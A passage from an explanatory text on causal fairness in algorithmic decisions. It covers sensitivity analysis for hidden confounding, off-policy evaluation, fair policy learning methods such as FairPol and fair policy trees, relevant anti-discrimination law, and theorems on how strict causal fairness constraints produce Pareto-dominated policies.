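Byun and colleagues applied the method to US records of Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19. Without a limit on confounding, the bounds were useless, because deaths were rarer than treatments and doctors might have treated all or none of the patients who would have died without the drug. The researchers therefore limited confounding by assuming that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would die without the drug were between 1/*γ* and *γ* times as likely to receive it as those who would survive without it.

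Under this assumption, among patients who would die, Black patients were treated at a lower rate than white patients if *γ* was at most 1.11, and at a lower rate than Asian patients if it was at most 1.21. For comparison, the researchers estimated that a diabetes diagnosis changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that a hidden factor would need more influence than diabetes to explain the inequality. But 1.11 is only slightly above 1.09, and a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could easily have more influence than that.

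A wide range can still decide the outcome of an audit if the whole range lies on one side of the legal limit. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit that allowed an unfairness score of at most 0.05. Under the strongest confounding considered, the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 0.21, so the auditor could report a violation without knowing its exact size.

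### Which criteria are most fragile

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, consider three problems besides hidden confounding that can make records misleading. The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure employees' quality. Some people may be missing from the data. The organisation's other decisions may change outcomes, as when a lender charges some borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. All 14 standard fairness datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

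The researchers trained predictors to satisfy common fairness criteria on these datasets, then calculated how unfair each predictor could really be if the data were slightly wrong. Equal rates of favourable predictions were the most robust criterion, because errors in the outcomes can't affect them. Predictive parity was the most fragile. It requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group has the predicted outcome. Equalized odds, which compares predictions among people with the same outcome, was less robust than equal rates but more robust than predictive parity.

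Small errors can matter a great deal if they all affect the people whom a criterion compares. If only 10% of borrowers default, wrong labels for 5% of all borrowers could affect half of the defaulters. For one predictor that satisfied equalized odds, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough to raise the upper bound on unfairness to its maximum possible value. Real errors would seldom combine as badly as in this worst case, but an auditor who reports that the predictor satisfies the criterion needs some reason to think that the errors in the data don't.

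Additional assumptions can narrow the range, but they may be wrong. In an analysis of COMPAS data, removing one arrow from the graph was enough to identify one error rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding more one at a time, so that the analyst can see which assumption is responsible for the result.

### When part of the graph is unknown

Causal discovery often shows that two characteristics are directly related but not which affects which. Suppose the agency accepts qualification as a reason for giving someone a place, and its rule also uses work experience. If qualification leads to experience, the agency should compare the experience of people from different groups at the same level of qualification. If experience leads to qualification, it should compare the groups' experience overall. So the same rule can be more unfair under one graph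 than the other.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, list the possible directions of the uncertain arrows, calculate the unfairness in each resulting graph, and penalise the average while training a predictor. The average can hide a large unfair effect under one graph. If a rule has an unfair effect of 2 points under one of two possible graphs and 16 under the other, the average is 9, and a designer with a limit of 10 would accept it. A designer who wants a guarantee should limit the largest effect across the graphs instead.

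A safer option is to use only characteristics that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect under any possible graph. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, this removed nearly all unfairness but made predictions much less accurate. In a credit dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, they found no such characteristics. Both options assume no hidden confounders, so they address uncertainty about the directions of arrows but not about missing variables.

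### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Instead of only measuring the uncertainty, a designer can choose a policy that does well whichever possibility is true. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, limit hidden confounding with the *marginal sensitivity model*:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ \le\ \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\ \le\ \Lambda$$

Here *e(x)* is the chance that someone with recorded characteristics *x* received the action in the past, and *e(x,u)* is that chance given the unrecorded factors *u* as well. If Λ is 1, the unrecorded factors made no difference to who received the action. In the motivation example, caseworkers trained half of the less qualified worse-off applicants overall (odds of 1 to 1), but 80% of the motivated ones (4 to 1) and 20% of the others (1 to 4), so Λ is 4.

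The table shows what the agency could conclude from those records about these applicants, and about the gap under the policy with equal average benefit, if it knew all the other employment rates.

| Assumed limit Λ | Chance of a job if trained | Effect of training (points) | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 32 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 34.5–59.5% | 13.5 to 49 | 8.3 to 23.3 |
| 4 | 28.8–66.3% | −6.3 to 57.5 | 4.3 to 26.8 |
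| No limit | 23–73% | −34 to 66 | 0.2 to 30.2 |

The true figures are 40%, 20 points and 20 points. An agency that assumed no confounding would be confident in the wrong figures. If it used the correct limit of 4, its ranges would contain the true figures, but it couldn't rule out that training does harm.

*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) limits the share of people affected by confounding but not how strong the confounding is among them. If unrecorded impressions could have distorted decisions about at most 10% of these applicants, their chance of a job after training would be between 39% and 52%, and the gap would be between 13 and 20.5 points. This kind of limit suits an agency whose caseworkers normally follow a formula but sometimes make exceptions.

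Jin and colleagues consider two cautious rules. The first picks the policy with the best worst-case average outcome, so it acts when the lowest possible outcome with the action is better than the lowest possible outcome without it. The second picks the policy with the best worst-case improvement over giving nobody the action, so it acts only when the lowest possible outcome with the action is better than the highest possible outcome without it. At a limit of 4, the less qualified worse-off applicants have at least a 28.8% chance of a job if trained, and between 8.8% and 35% if not. The first rule would train them because 28.8% is above 8.8%, but the second would not because 28.8% is below 35%.

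The researchers applied the first rule to Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from low-income families. Their data covered 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended another preschool and 1,051 attended none. The outcome was a vocabulary test score. Parents who value early education may also teach their children more at home, so hidden confounding is likely.

When the analysis ignored this possibility, the recommended policy sent no one to Head Start and assigned disadvantaged children to other preschools, which charge fees. To choose a realistic limit, the researchers left out each recorded characteristic in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of attending each kind of preschool changed. Leaving out family income changed the odds most and gave a limit of 3.6. At that limit, the recommended policy assigned a disadvantaged group, with lower family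 incomes and less educated mothers, to Head Start and most other children to no preschool. The recommendation was stable for limits between 1.5 and 4.

This reanalysis shows that the original recommendation depended on assuming no hidden confounding. It gives weaker support to the claim that the new policy would raise test scores. The range of possible outcomes is wider for options that few similar children chose in the past, so a rule based on the worst case tends to favour the options that similar children often chose. Disadvantaged children may be assigned to Head Start partly because many children like them already attended it. That could also explain the fit between the policy and the programme's mission, which Jin and colleagues emphasise.

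Their rules protect only the average outcome. To protect fairness also, a designer has to require that the fairness constraint hold even in the worst case. Suppose again that training adds between 10 and 30 points for less qualified worse-off applicants, and the agency wants to be sure not to widen the 20-point gap. It could train 125 highly qualified better-off applicants, all 300 less qualified worse-off applicants and 75 highly qualified worse-off ones. The gap would then be between 8 and 20 points. If the effect is 20 points, this policy creates 105 extra jobs, compared with 120 under equal average benefit.

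### When the range includes zero

Critics can object that such wide ranges give a decision maker no guidance. In Jin and colleagues' own analysis of a large United States job-training study, the best policy trained nearly all of the 9,223 applicants when they assumed no hidden confounding. When they allowed hidden confounding up to a limit of only 1.5, the lowest possible effect was negative for almost everyone, and the rule based on improvement trained hardly anyone. They preferred a limit of 2.5 for that rule.

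One reply is that the organisation can keep its existing decision whenever the range of possible effects includes zero. Jin and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for an organisation that wants the largest guaranteed improvement over its baseline policy and has no limit on places. The ranges then do give guidance, because they show which decisions the evidence justifies changing.

This reply is less convincing when people suspect that the baseline policy is unfair. If caseworkers rarely gave training to members of one group, the agency has few trained members to learn from, so its ranges for that group will be wide. Keeping the old decisions would then mean continuing to refuse that group training because the agency had refused it before.

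Another option is to minimise the largest possible *regret*, the loss from not having made the best choice. When the effect of training could be anywhere from −6.3 to 57.5 points, refusing everyone could lead to a far larger loss than training everyone. The policy with the smallest maximum regret trains about 90% of these applicants, chosen by lottery, and loses at most 5.6 points. The agency could also use the results of the lottery to narrow the range of possible effects.

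## Estimating the policy and testing it before use

Even if no hidden factor influenced past decisions, an organisation has only a limited number of records for judging an untried policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate what another would achieve. The organisation uses the same estimates to choose the policy, check whether it meets its fairness constraint and decide whether to adopt it, so an error in them can affect all three.

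### Scoring an untried policy

Suppose again that the agency's caseworkers trained 70% of highly qualified and 20% of less qualified better-off applicants, and half of the worse-off applicants at each qualification level. The agency wants to know what would have happened under the policy with equal average benefit, which gives places to 200 highly qualified better-off applicants and all 300 less qualified worse-off ones.

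One method is *outcome regression*. The agency fits a model that predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics and the action, then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. If there are only four kinds of applicants, the agency can use the recorded average outcome for each kind and action instead of a model. It needs a model when applicants differ in dozens of characteristics, and that model has to extrapolate wherever few similar people received the action.

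Inverse probability weighting uses the recorded outcomes directly. It weights each past case by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the caseworkers' probability of taking it.

| Applicants | Past action | New probability ÷ old | Weight | Jobs on record | Weighted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off, high | Trained | 67% ÷ 70% | 0.95 | 189 | 180 |
| Better-off, high | Untrained | 33% ÷ 30% | 1.11 | 54 | 60 |
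| Better-off, low | Untrained | 100% ÷ 80% | 1.25 | 64 | 80 |
| Worse-off, high | Untrained | 100% ÷ 50% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Worse-off, low | Trained | 100% ÷ 50% | 2 | 60 | 120 |

All other cases have a weight of zero, because the new policy would never take the action the caseworkers took. The weighted jobs add up to 540, which is the right answer.

The *doubly robust* method starts from the regression and uses weighting to correct it. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, use a score for each past case that amounts to

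$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid S,X)\,\hat m_a(S,X)+\frac{\pi(A\mid S,X)}{e(A\mid S,X)}\big(Y-\hat m_A(S,X)\big)$$

Here *m̂ₐ* is the predicted outcome under action *a*, and *e* is the caseworkers' probability of the action they took. Suppose the agency's model predicts that 50% of less qualified worse-off applicants would find jobs after training, but the true figure is 40%. Regression alone would count 30 jobs too many. Of the 150 such applicants who were trained last year, the model predicts that 75 would find jobs, but only 60 did. Giving this shortfall of 15 a weight of 2 removes the 30 extra jobs. If the predictions are right and the probabilities wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so weighting them adds no bias. The method therefore needs only one of the two to be right, though it can't correct for motivation that nobody recorded.

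### Why fairness is harder to estimate than value

A gap between groups is estimated less precisely than an overall average because it is the difference between two estimates, each based on only part of the data. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the overall average when the groups are the same size, and 3.3 times when one group makes up 10% of the population. With 1,000 records, the agency's weighted estimate of the employment rate is 54%, give or take about 4 points, and its estimate of the gap is 20 points, give or take about 8.

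Large weights make this worse. If a policy trained every less qualified better-off applicant, the 40 whom caseworkers trained would represent all 200, with a weight of 5 each. One extra job among those 40 would add five jobs to the estimate.

An algorithm designed to limit the gap in outcomes between groups can also fail if its estimate of that gap is wrong. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) study when to send patients reminders to collect their prescriptions. Women collected theirs more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise collections widened the difference. Their algorithm gives more weight to the group with worse outcomes whenever the estimated gap exceeds a limit. They use doubly robust estimates because regression can be badly biased when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. They also warn that the other group's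 weight can become negative, which would make the algorithm favor policies that worsen that group's outcomes.

A policy can satisfy a constraint in the sample but violate it outside the sample. An algorithm that maximises jobs will often push the estimated gap to the limit, and the true gap will then exceed the limit about half the time. Searching through many policies makes this more likely, because the search tends to select policies whose gaps are underestimated in the sample. The agency could leave a margin by requiring an estimated gap below about 18.6 points, which would make it 95% confident that the true gap is below 25. Guo and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, RobinHood, uses a cautious upper bound of this kind, and they think it can give up too much value.

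### Hiding the attribute from the policy

Frauen and colleagues combine doubly robust estimation with *action fairness* and *value fairness*. Their version of action fairness requires decisions to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, so each group receives the action at the same rate. Bian and colleagues' version instead compares people with the same recorded characteristics. Value fairness concerns average outcomes and takes two forms. *Envy-free fairness* caps the gap between group averages, and *max-min fairness* makes the lowest group average as high as possible.

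Max-min fairness provably adds nothing if the policy can use the attribute freely, because the best policy for each group is then also the best overall. The proof assumes unlimited places. With 500 places, the agency's most-jobs policy leaves the worse-off group at 40% employment, whereas max-min fairness would give that group every place and raise its employment to 48%.

Equal treatment can create a gap in outcomes. In one invented example, 80% of students are men, and half of each sex have high grades. A programme helps men with high grades, harms women with high grades, and harms everyone with low grades. A policy that admits only men with high grades gives both sexes an average outcome of 1. If the policy must ignore sex, the best choice is to admit everyone with high grades, and the women's average falls to 0. If it must also satisfy max-min fairness, it admits a third of the students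 with high grades, and both sexes average two thirds.

The method, FairPol, has two steps. In the first, a neural network converts each person's non-sensitive characteristics into a *representation*, a short list of numbers. A second network tries to predict the outcome from these numbers, and a third tries to guess the sensitive attribute. The first network learns to help the second and confuse the third, by minimising

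$$\mathcal L_{\text{outcome}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{confusion}}$$

The confusion term is smallest when the third network can do no better than guess, and a larger *γ* puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute. In the second step, another network learns a policy from the representation alone. It maximises the estimated value, the value minus a penalty for the gap between groups, or the lowest group value:

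$$\hat V(\pi),\qquad \hat V(\pi)-\lambda\max_{s,s'}\big|\hat V_s(\pi)-\hat V_{s'}(\pi)\big|,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_s \hat V_s(\pi)$$

The outcome network predicts results without using the action each person received as an input. Its training therefore favours information that predicts people's outcomes, which may not be what predicts whom the action would help. Even if one network cannot predict the attribute from the representation, a better one might.

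Frauen and colleagues also prove how far a policy's true value could fall below its estimate. With probability at least 1 − *p*,

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi)-2CK\left(R_n+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/p)}{n}}\right)$$

*C* is the largest possible size of an outcome, *n* is the number of records, and *R_n* measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. *K* is 1 for regression, but for the other two methods it grows as the rarest past action becomes less common. The bound for the lowest group value also divides the error by the smallest group's share of the population and adds a further term, so it is much looser when a group is small.

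These bounds show what makes estimates unreliable, but they are too loose to certify a policy. For the agency's 1,000 records, even with *K* at 1 and *R_n* at zero, they guarantee with 95% confidence only that the employment rate is no more than 34 percentage points below the estimate. For the worse-off group's rate, the margin is over 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The bounds also treat the predictions and past probabilities as known, but in practice both must be estimated.

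### The lending and health-insurance experiments

The first experiment used 3,000 simulated loan applications, with 80% for training and the rest for testing. The figures below are for the doubly robust method and have been multiplied by ten. In the last column, zero means perfectly equal treatment.

| Policy | Overall value | First group | Second group | Action unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
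| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 2.42 |
| Action fairness only | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| With envy-free fairness | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| With max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

FairPol removed most of the unequal treatment and lost less than a fifth of the overall value. Nearly all of the loss fell on the first group. Adding max-min fairness restored that group's value but halved the second group's. The lowest group value was 0.73 with max-min fairness and 0.74 under the unrestricted policy, although Frauen and colleagues write that max-min fairness raised it. Compared with the unrestricted policy, max-min fairness made one group much worse off and did not help the other.

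The outcome in this simulation could also represent the lender's profit, as they suggest. Equal value would then mean the lender earns the same amount from each group, which is not obviously fair to borrowers. A lender would do better to measure fairness by a separate outcome, as Bian and colleagues do when they maximise an insurer's revenue but compare customers' welfare.

The attribute was harder to hide with less data. Action unfairness averaged 0.53 with 1,000 records, 0.23 with 3,000 and 0.15 with 5,000. It also varied widely between runs with 1,000 records. The choice of estimator mattered once the predictions and past probabilities had to be estimated. Policies learned by regression then had an average value of 0.88, compared with 1.02 for the other two methods.

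The second experiment used data on 24,646 people from the Oregon health insurance experiment, in which a 2008 lottery offered free public insurance to low-income adults. The policy was meant to reduce their medical costs without discriminating by sex. Action fairness cut the correlation between sex and the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015, and lowered the estimated value from 0.137 to 0.130. Max-min fairness then raised the men's value from 0.093 to 0.100, but this increase was smaller than the variation between runs. The lottery was random, but the action being evaluated was enrolment in the programme, and people chose whether to enrol. The estimates therefore still depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

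### Fair policies that people can read

A caseworker can't explain a neural network's decision to an applicant. Bearth and colleagues use *policy trees*, which assign people to programmes through a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 30. To make the tree fair, they replace each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group before learning the tree. Someone who earned more than 70% of foreign women is treated like someone who earned more than 70% of Swiss men. They then convert each cut-off back into ordinary units, so the earnings threshold differs between groups.

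When a cut-off falls among people who share the same value, the method chooses between them at random. Among the agency's better-off applicants, the less qualified occupy the lowest 40% of ranks, compared with the lowest 60% in the worse-off group. The best policy based on these ranks trains people between the 40th and 90th percentiles and creates 110 extra jobs. A representation without random ranks would have to discard qualification completely, and the resulting lottery would create 95. The best policy with equal training rates for the two groups creates 125. Requiring the inputs to be independent of group is therefore stricter than requiring only the decisions to be, and it can result in fewer extra jobs.

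Bearth and colleagues applied the method to 64,262 people in the Swiss unemployment records. They treated sex and nationality as the sensitive attributes, and the tree used age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. They measured unfairness with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 if programme and group are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly associated.

| Policy | Months in employment | Cramér's V |
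|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fair tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

The version in the table also adjusts the estimated benefits of each programme by rank. It reduced the association by about 70% without any measurable loss of employment. However, there was very little employment to lose, since sending everyone to a computer course gives perfect equality and lowers average employment by only 0.009 months, about a quarter of a day. Although the adjustment left average employment unchanged, 5.0% of people gained and 4.9% lost.

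Some unfairness remained, and the fair tree's score was slightly worse than the caseworkers'. The method adjusts each characteristic separately, so a combination such as age and earnings can still reveal a person's group. Bearth and colleagues also ignored limits on places, so their policies send everyone to a programme.

### Whether the law allows race or sex as an input

The fair tree uses a person's sex and nationality before any other information when making a decision. FairPol uses such sensitive attributes only in training. This difference can determine whether an organisation is allowed to use a method, because a rule that produces equal rates by treating groups differently may count as discrimination.

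In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to consider race or sex when evaluating creditworthiness. Except in mortgage lending, it also generally forbids them to ask applicants about either, so many lenders lack the data to check their own policies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, and a hiring rule built like the Swiss tree could easily violate it. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. The order reduced federal pressure to check results by group, but it did not permit organisations to use race or sex as an input.

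The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer use sex to set individual premiums. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This permission does not by itself make it lawful to treat people differently by ethnic origin.

### Checks before use

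The designer should begin by checking overlap in each group separately, since an action may be common overall but almost never taken in one group. Bearth and colleagues dropped 7.7% of their evaluation sample because too few similar people had received some of the programmes. An organisation that drops people for this reason should report how many it dropped from each group.

A designer can also allow only actions that were common enough in the past. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study policies that write messages, where almost no exact message appears twice. They sort messages into a few types and let the policy choose only types that the old system used with at least a minimum probability for similar people. Such a limit makes estimates more reliable but can preserve old habits. With a minimum of 25%, the agency could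 never train less qualified, better-off applicants, because caseworkers had trained only 20% of them.

The next check is to estimate each group's outcomes, and the gap between groups, on records not used to build the policy. Bearth and colleagues used 40% of their data to estimate the programmes' effects, 40% to learn the trees and 20% to evaluate them. The held-out records give a valid test only once, because if the agency changes its policy in response to the result and tests again on the same records, it has started fitting the policy to them.

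The designer should also vary the *utility function*, the formula that scores outcomes. Suppose the agency values one job for a worse-off applicant as much as *w* jobs for better-off applicants. If *w* is between 1 and 1.5, the best policy is the one that produces the most jobs. Between 1.5 and 3, it is the policy with equal average benefit, and above 3, the agency should give every place to the worse-off group. An agency that is unsure whether *w* is 1.4 or 1.6 therefore doesn't yet know which policy it prefers. The period over which outcomes are counted can also matter. When Bearth and colleagues counted only employment in later months, after most courses had ended, the fair trees sent more people to vocational courses and lost slightly more value, and the association with sex and nationality almost disappeared.

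All of these checks rely on old records, so they cannot reveal a hidden confounder or show whether a course still works once it has grown. A staged trial can do both. The agency could randomly assign some applicants to the new policy and some to the old one, compare their outcomes, and expand the new policy only if the results are good. It would need about 1,500 applicants to estimate the change in the overall employment rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 6,100 to estimate the change in the gap with the same precision. At the agency's present size, 6,100 applicants would take six years. A smaller trial could still detect a large harm early, and the agency could learn more from each applicant by including only those whom the two policies would treat differently.

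## What the constraints cost, and whom

Even if the agency had perfect estimates and could find the best policy that exactly satisfies its chosen criterion, a different policy might still create more jobs and give the worse-off group more places. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is usually the case under three causal criteria: counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness.

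The agency's figures show the same pattern. The table gives the policy that creates the most jobs under each requirement.

| Requirement | Places for worse-off group | Extra jobs, better-off | Extra jobs, worse-off | Extra jobs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal fairness | 250 | 55 | 40 | 95 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | 261 | 45 | 52 | 97 |
| No direct effect of group | 200 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
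| Equal average benefit | 300 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If training harms nobody, only a lottery satisfies principal fairness. To satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, the agency must train 68% of less qualified better-off applicants but only 34% of highly qualified ones, who gain three times as much from training. "No direct effect of group" is a form of path-specific fairness that lets the agency consider qualification when giving out places. Under it, the agency trains all the highly qualified applicants.

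Anyone who wants more jobs, more places for the worse-off group, or both would prefer the policy with equal average benefit over the other three policies. Those three are *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning every stakeholder in some class strictly prefers the same feasible alternative. An alternative is feasible if it uses no more places than the organisation has.

### The stakeholders in the theorem

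Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that each stakeholder judges a policy by adding up the value of the places it gives. In their main example, a college admissions committee, the value of admitting an applicant is

$$u(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid s,x]+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[s=\text{target group}],\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second is a bonus for admitting someone from a group whose enrolment the college wants to increase, and committee members may disagree about its size. More generally, the theorem applies to any stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group.

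Because members agree on how to rank applicants within each group, every efficient policy admits everyone above some cut-off in each group and nobody below it. Suppose a college rejects one applicant and admits another from the same group whom every member ranks lower. Swapping them would keep the number of places and the balance between groups the same, and every member would prefer the result, so the first policy was inefficient. The cut-offs can differ between groups because members disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.

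Some reasonable people fall outside this class. An official who gives priority to need would train the less qualified better-off applicants before the highly qualified ones, because the less qualified are less likely to find work without help. An official who wants the most jobs would do the reverse. These two officials rank applicants within a group differently, so the theorem does not show that both would prefer the same alternative to a constrained policy.

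### Too many conditions for the cut-offs

An organisation that uses cut-offs to fill a fixed number of places from two groups can choose only how to divide the places between them, which is enough to satisfy one condition. For example, the agency could train 239 highly qualified better-off applicants and 261 less qualified worse-off ones. If training harms nobody, then in both groups the people it helps would have a 65% chance of a place. This policy creates 124 extra jobs, the most possible with 261 places for the worse-off group.

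But principal fairness also requires equal chances of training for people who would have a job with or without it. The same policy trains 55% of these people in the better-off group and 33% in the worse-off group, and the agency has no other cut-off to adjust.

Nilforoshan and colleagues turn this idea into a three-step proof. Counterfactual equalized odds requires that applicants who would graduate if admitted have the same chance of admission in each group. One group's cut-off therefore determines the other's, and the number of places then determines both. As a result, in almost every population, at most one efficient policy can satisfy the criterion.

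Next, they change the population slightly by moving some applicants across a cut-off, choosing only those who would not graduate if admitted. The policy from the first step is still the only candidate, but the criterion also requires equal chances among applicants who would not graduate, and almost every such change makes those chances unequal. Finally, they show that the exceptions remain negligible across all possible populations, not only within one family of slightly altered ones.

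"Almost every" here means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible populations, just as a line drawn on a dartboard has no area. If there are *m* possible combinations of characteristics and potential outcomes, a population is a list of *m* shares that add up to one, which is a point in a space with *m* − 1 dimensions. With continuous characteristics, the space has infinitely many dimensions and no ordinary measure of volume, so the researchers use a generalisation called *prevalence*.

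The theorem also assumes that no sizeable share of applicants has exactly the same value to a stakeholder. The agency has only four kinds of applicants, so the theorem does not formally apply, but the calculations above lead to the same conclusion.

The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and a policy can be strongly Pareto dominated even if the loss is tiny. The theorem also covers only constraints that require exact equality. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to more fairness criteria in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and they think the spirit of the critique also applies to approximate constraints. But if an organisation only has to keep a gap below some limit, an efficient policy may well satisfy the constraint, and the cases where it does are no longer negligible. An organisation therefore has to calculate the loss for its own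 population.

### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants to a college that can admit half of them. About a third of the applicants belong to the target group. The simulation uses the causal graph from the earlier admissions example. Applicants in the target group have fewer educational opportunities on average, and therefore lower preparation and test scores. The researchers set λ to ¼, so admitting four students from the target group adds as much value as one more expected graduate.

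They calculated the best policy under each causal criterion. In every case, another policy would have admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the college's best policy was to admit every applicant with probability one half. Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeated the exercise with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They mapped all the policies that satisfy each criterion and found no efficient ones.

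The simulation counts every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have earned a degree elsewhere. In the model, admission raises a person's chance of a degree by at most about 12 percentage points, and it helps most when that chance is close to 50%, which is more common among applicants in the target group. An education ministry that wanted to increase the total number of graduates would therefore rank applicants differently from the college, and would probably see less conflict between degrees and diversity. The theorem could still apply to stakeholders who agreed with the ministry's ranking, but the simulation is weak evidence about the size of the trade-off at a real college.

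### How counterfactual fairness can force a lottery

A second theorem explains the lottery. It applies to counterfactual fairness, and to path-specific fairness when the criterion compares people with the same recorded characteristics. For counterfactual fairness, the condition is

$$\pi(s,x)=\sum_{x'}P(X_{s'}=x'\mid s,x)\,\pi(s',x')$$

Here *π(s,x)* is an applicant's chance of a place, and *X_s′* is the characteristics she would have had in the other group. Her chance must equal the average chance of people in that group with the characteristics she might have had.

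Suppose anyone in either of the agency's groups might have had either level of qualification in the other group. Suppose also that highly qualified better-off applicants have the highest chance of a place, say 50%. Had they been in the worse-off group, some would have been highly qualified and others less qualified, so the chances of those two kinds of worse-off applicant must average 50%. Neither chance can be higher than 50%, the maximum, so both must equal 50%.

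Everyone in the worse-off group therefore has a 50% chance. A less qualified better-off applicant's chance must equal an average over the worse-off group, so it is also 50%. All applicants have the same chance, regardless of qualification.

Recording more characteristics helps only if the sensitive attribute doesn't affect them. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, a fair policy could select applicants by age but still not by test score.

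The argument fails if a change of group would shift every score by the same amount. If every woman, like Nancy in the earlier example, would have scored exactly 9 points lower as a man, each has only one possible counterpart, and there is nothing to average. The college could then admit women who score at least 59 and men who score at least 50, which selects on scores and is counterfactually fair. Any one-to-one match between the two groups' scores has the same effect, so methods that assume additive noise or matching ranks can produce policies other than lotteries.

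Nilforoshan and colleagues expect a constant shift to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways. In their simulation, path-specific fairness leads to a lottery only because the formula for test scores includes a term that multiplies opportunities by preparation. Changing race along the blocked path therefore shifts a score by four points plus an amount that depends on preparation, which the college cannot see. Without the term, the shift would be exactly four points, and cut-offs four points apart would satisfy the criterion. As with additive noise, no one can confirm from the records that the shift is constant.

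The lottery also depends on how we interpret the counterfactual. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine the college applying its rule to the score an applicant would have had in the other group. Kusner and colleagues instead base predictions on a background term, such as underlying ability, that they treat as known and that would be the same in either group.

The college can select on this term if the records determine it exactly. Otherwise, it has to estimate the term, and the estimate would change with the applicant's score even though her ability did not. A rule based on ability itself would then be fair, but one based on the estimate could fail the test that Nilforoshan and colleagues use.

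### Constraints that avoid the result

Counterfactual predictive parity, which compares the share of rejected applicants in each group who would have succeeded, is an exception to the first theorem. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it imposes only one condition, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it.

One constraint requires that the applicants a college rejects from each group would have been equally likely to graduate, on average. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this leads to a dominated policy in a common case, when the target group has a lower average chance of graduating. Their proof assumes that the chances in each group follow *beta distributions*, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a similar shape in both groups. If the college used one cut-off for everyone, the applicants it rejected from the target group would have been less likely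 to graduate than those it rejected from the other group. To meet the constraint, it has to set a higher cut-off for the target group. It could then produce more graduates and more diversity by replacing the weakest students it admitted from the other group with the strongest applicants it rejected from the target group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover equal selection rates or equal *false positive rates* either. False positive rates are equal when people who turn out not to have the predicted outcome are equally likely to be selected in each group. The agency's policy with equal training rates, for example, creates 125 extra jobs, the most possible when each group gets 250 places. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that researchers had already proved that group-specific cut-offs are the best way to satisfy constraints of this kind. It extends their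 results to organisations that want only partial equality, or that want to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

For path-specific fairness, the first theorem applies only to criteria that compare at least two kinds of people separately. It does not cover a limit on one unfair effect averaged over the whole population, like the one Nabi and colleagues use. Averaged limits have a different weakness, since opposite effects on different people can cancel out. *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) studies the consequences of averaged constraints and notes that statisticians already have tests for effects that vary between people.

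Limits on outcomes can also be compatible with efficiency. The policy with equal average benefit creates 120 extra jobs, the most possible with the 300 places it gives the worse-off group. It has to meet only one condition, that the average gains be equal, while matching the whole distribution of gains would add many more. When the agency also requires both groups to face the same possible harm from training, its best policy creates only 105 extra jobs and gives the worse-off group only 262 places.

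The law may rule out the efficient alternatives, since they usually need different cut-offs for different groups. In 2023, the United States Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. If the law forbade the agency to treat equally qualified people differently because of their group, every policy it could adopt would satisfy the "no direct effect" requirement. The agency could then create at most 110 extra jobs, with or without that requirement.

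### Fairness as a side constraint

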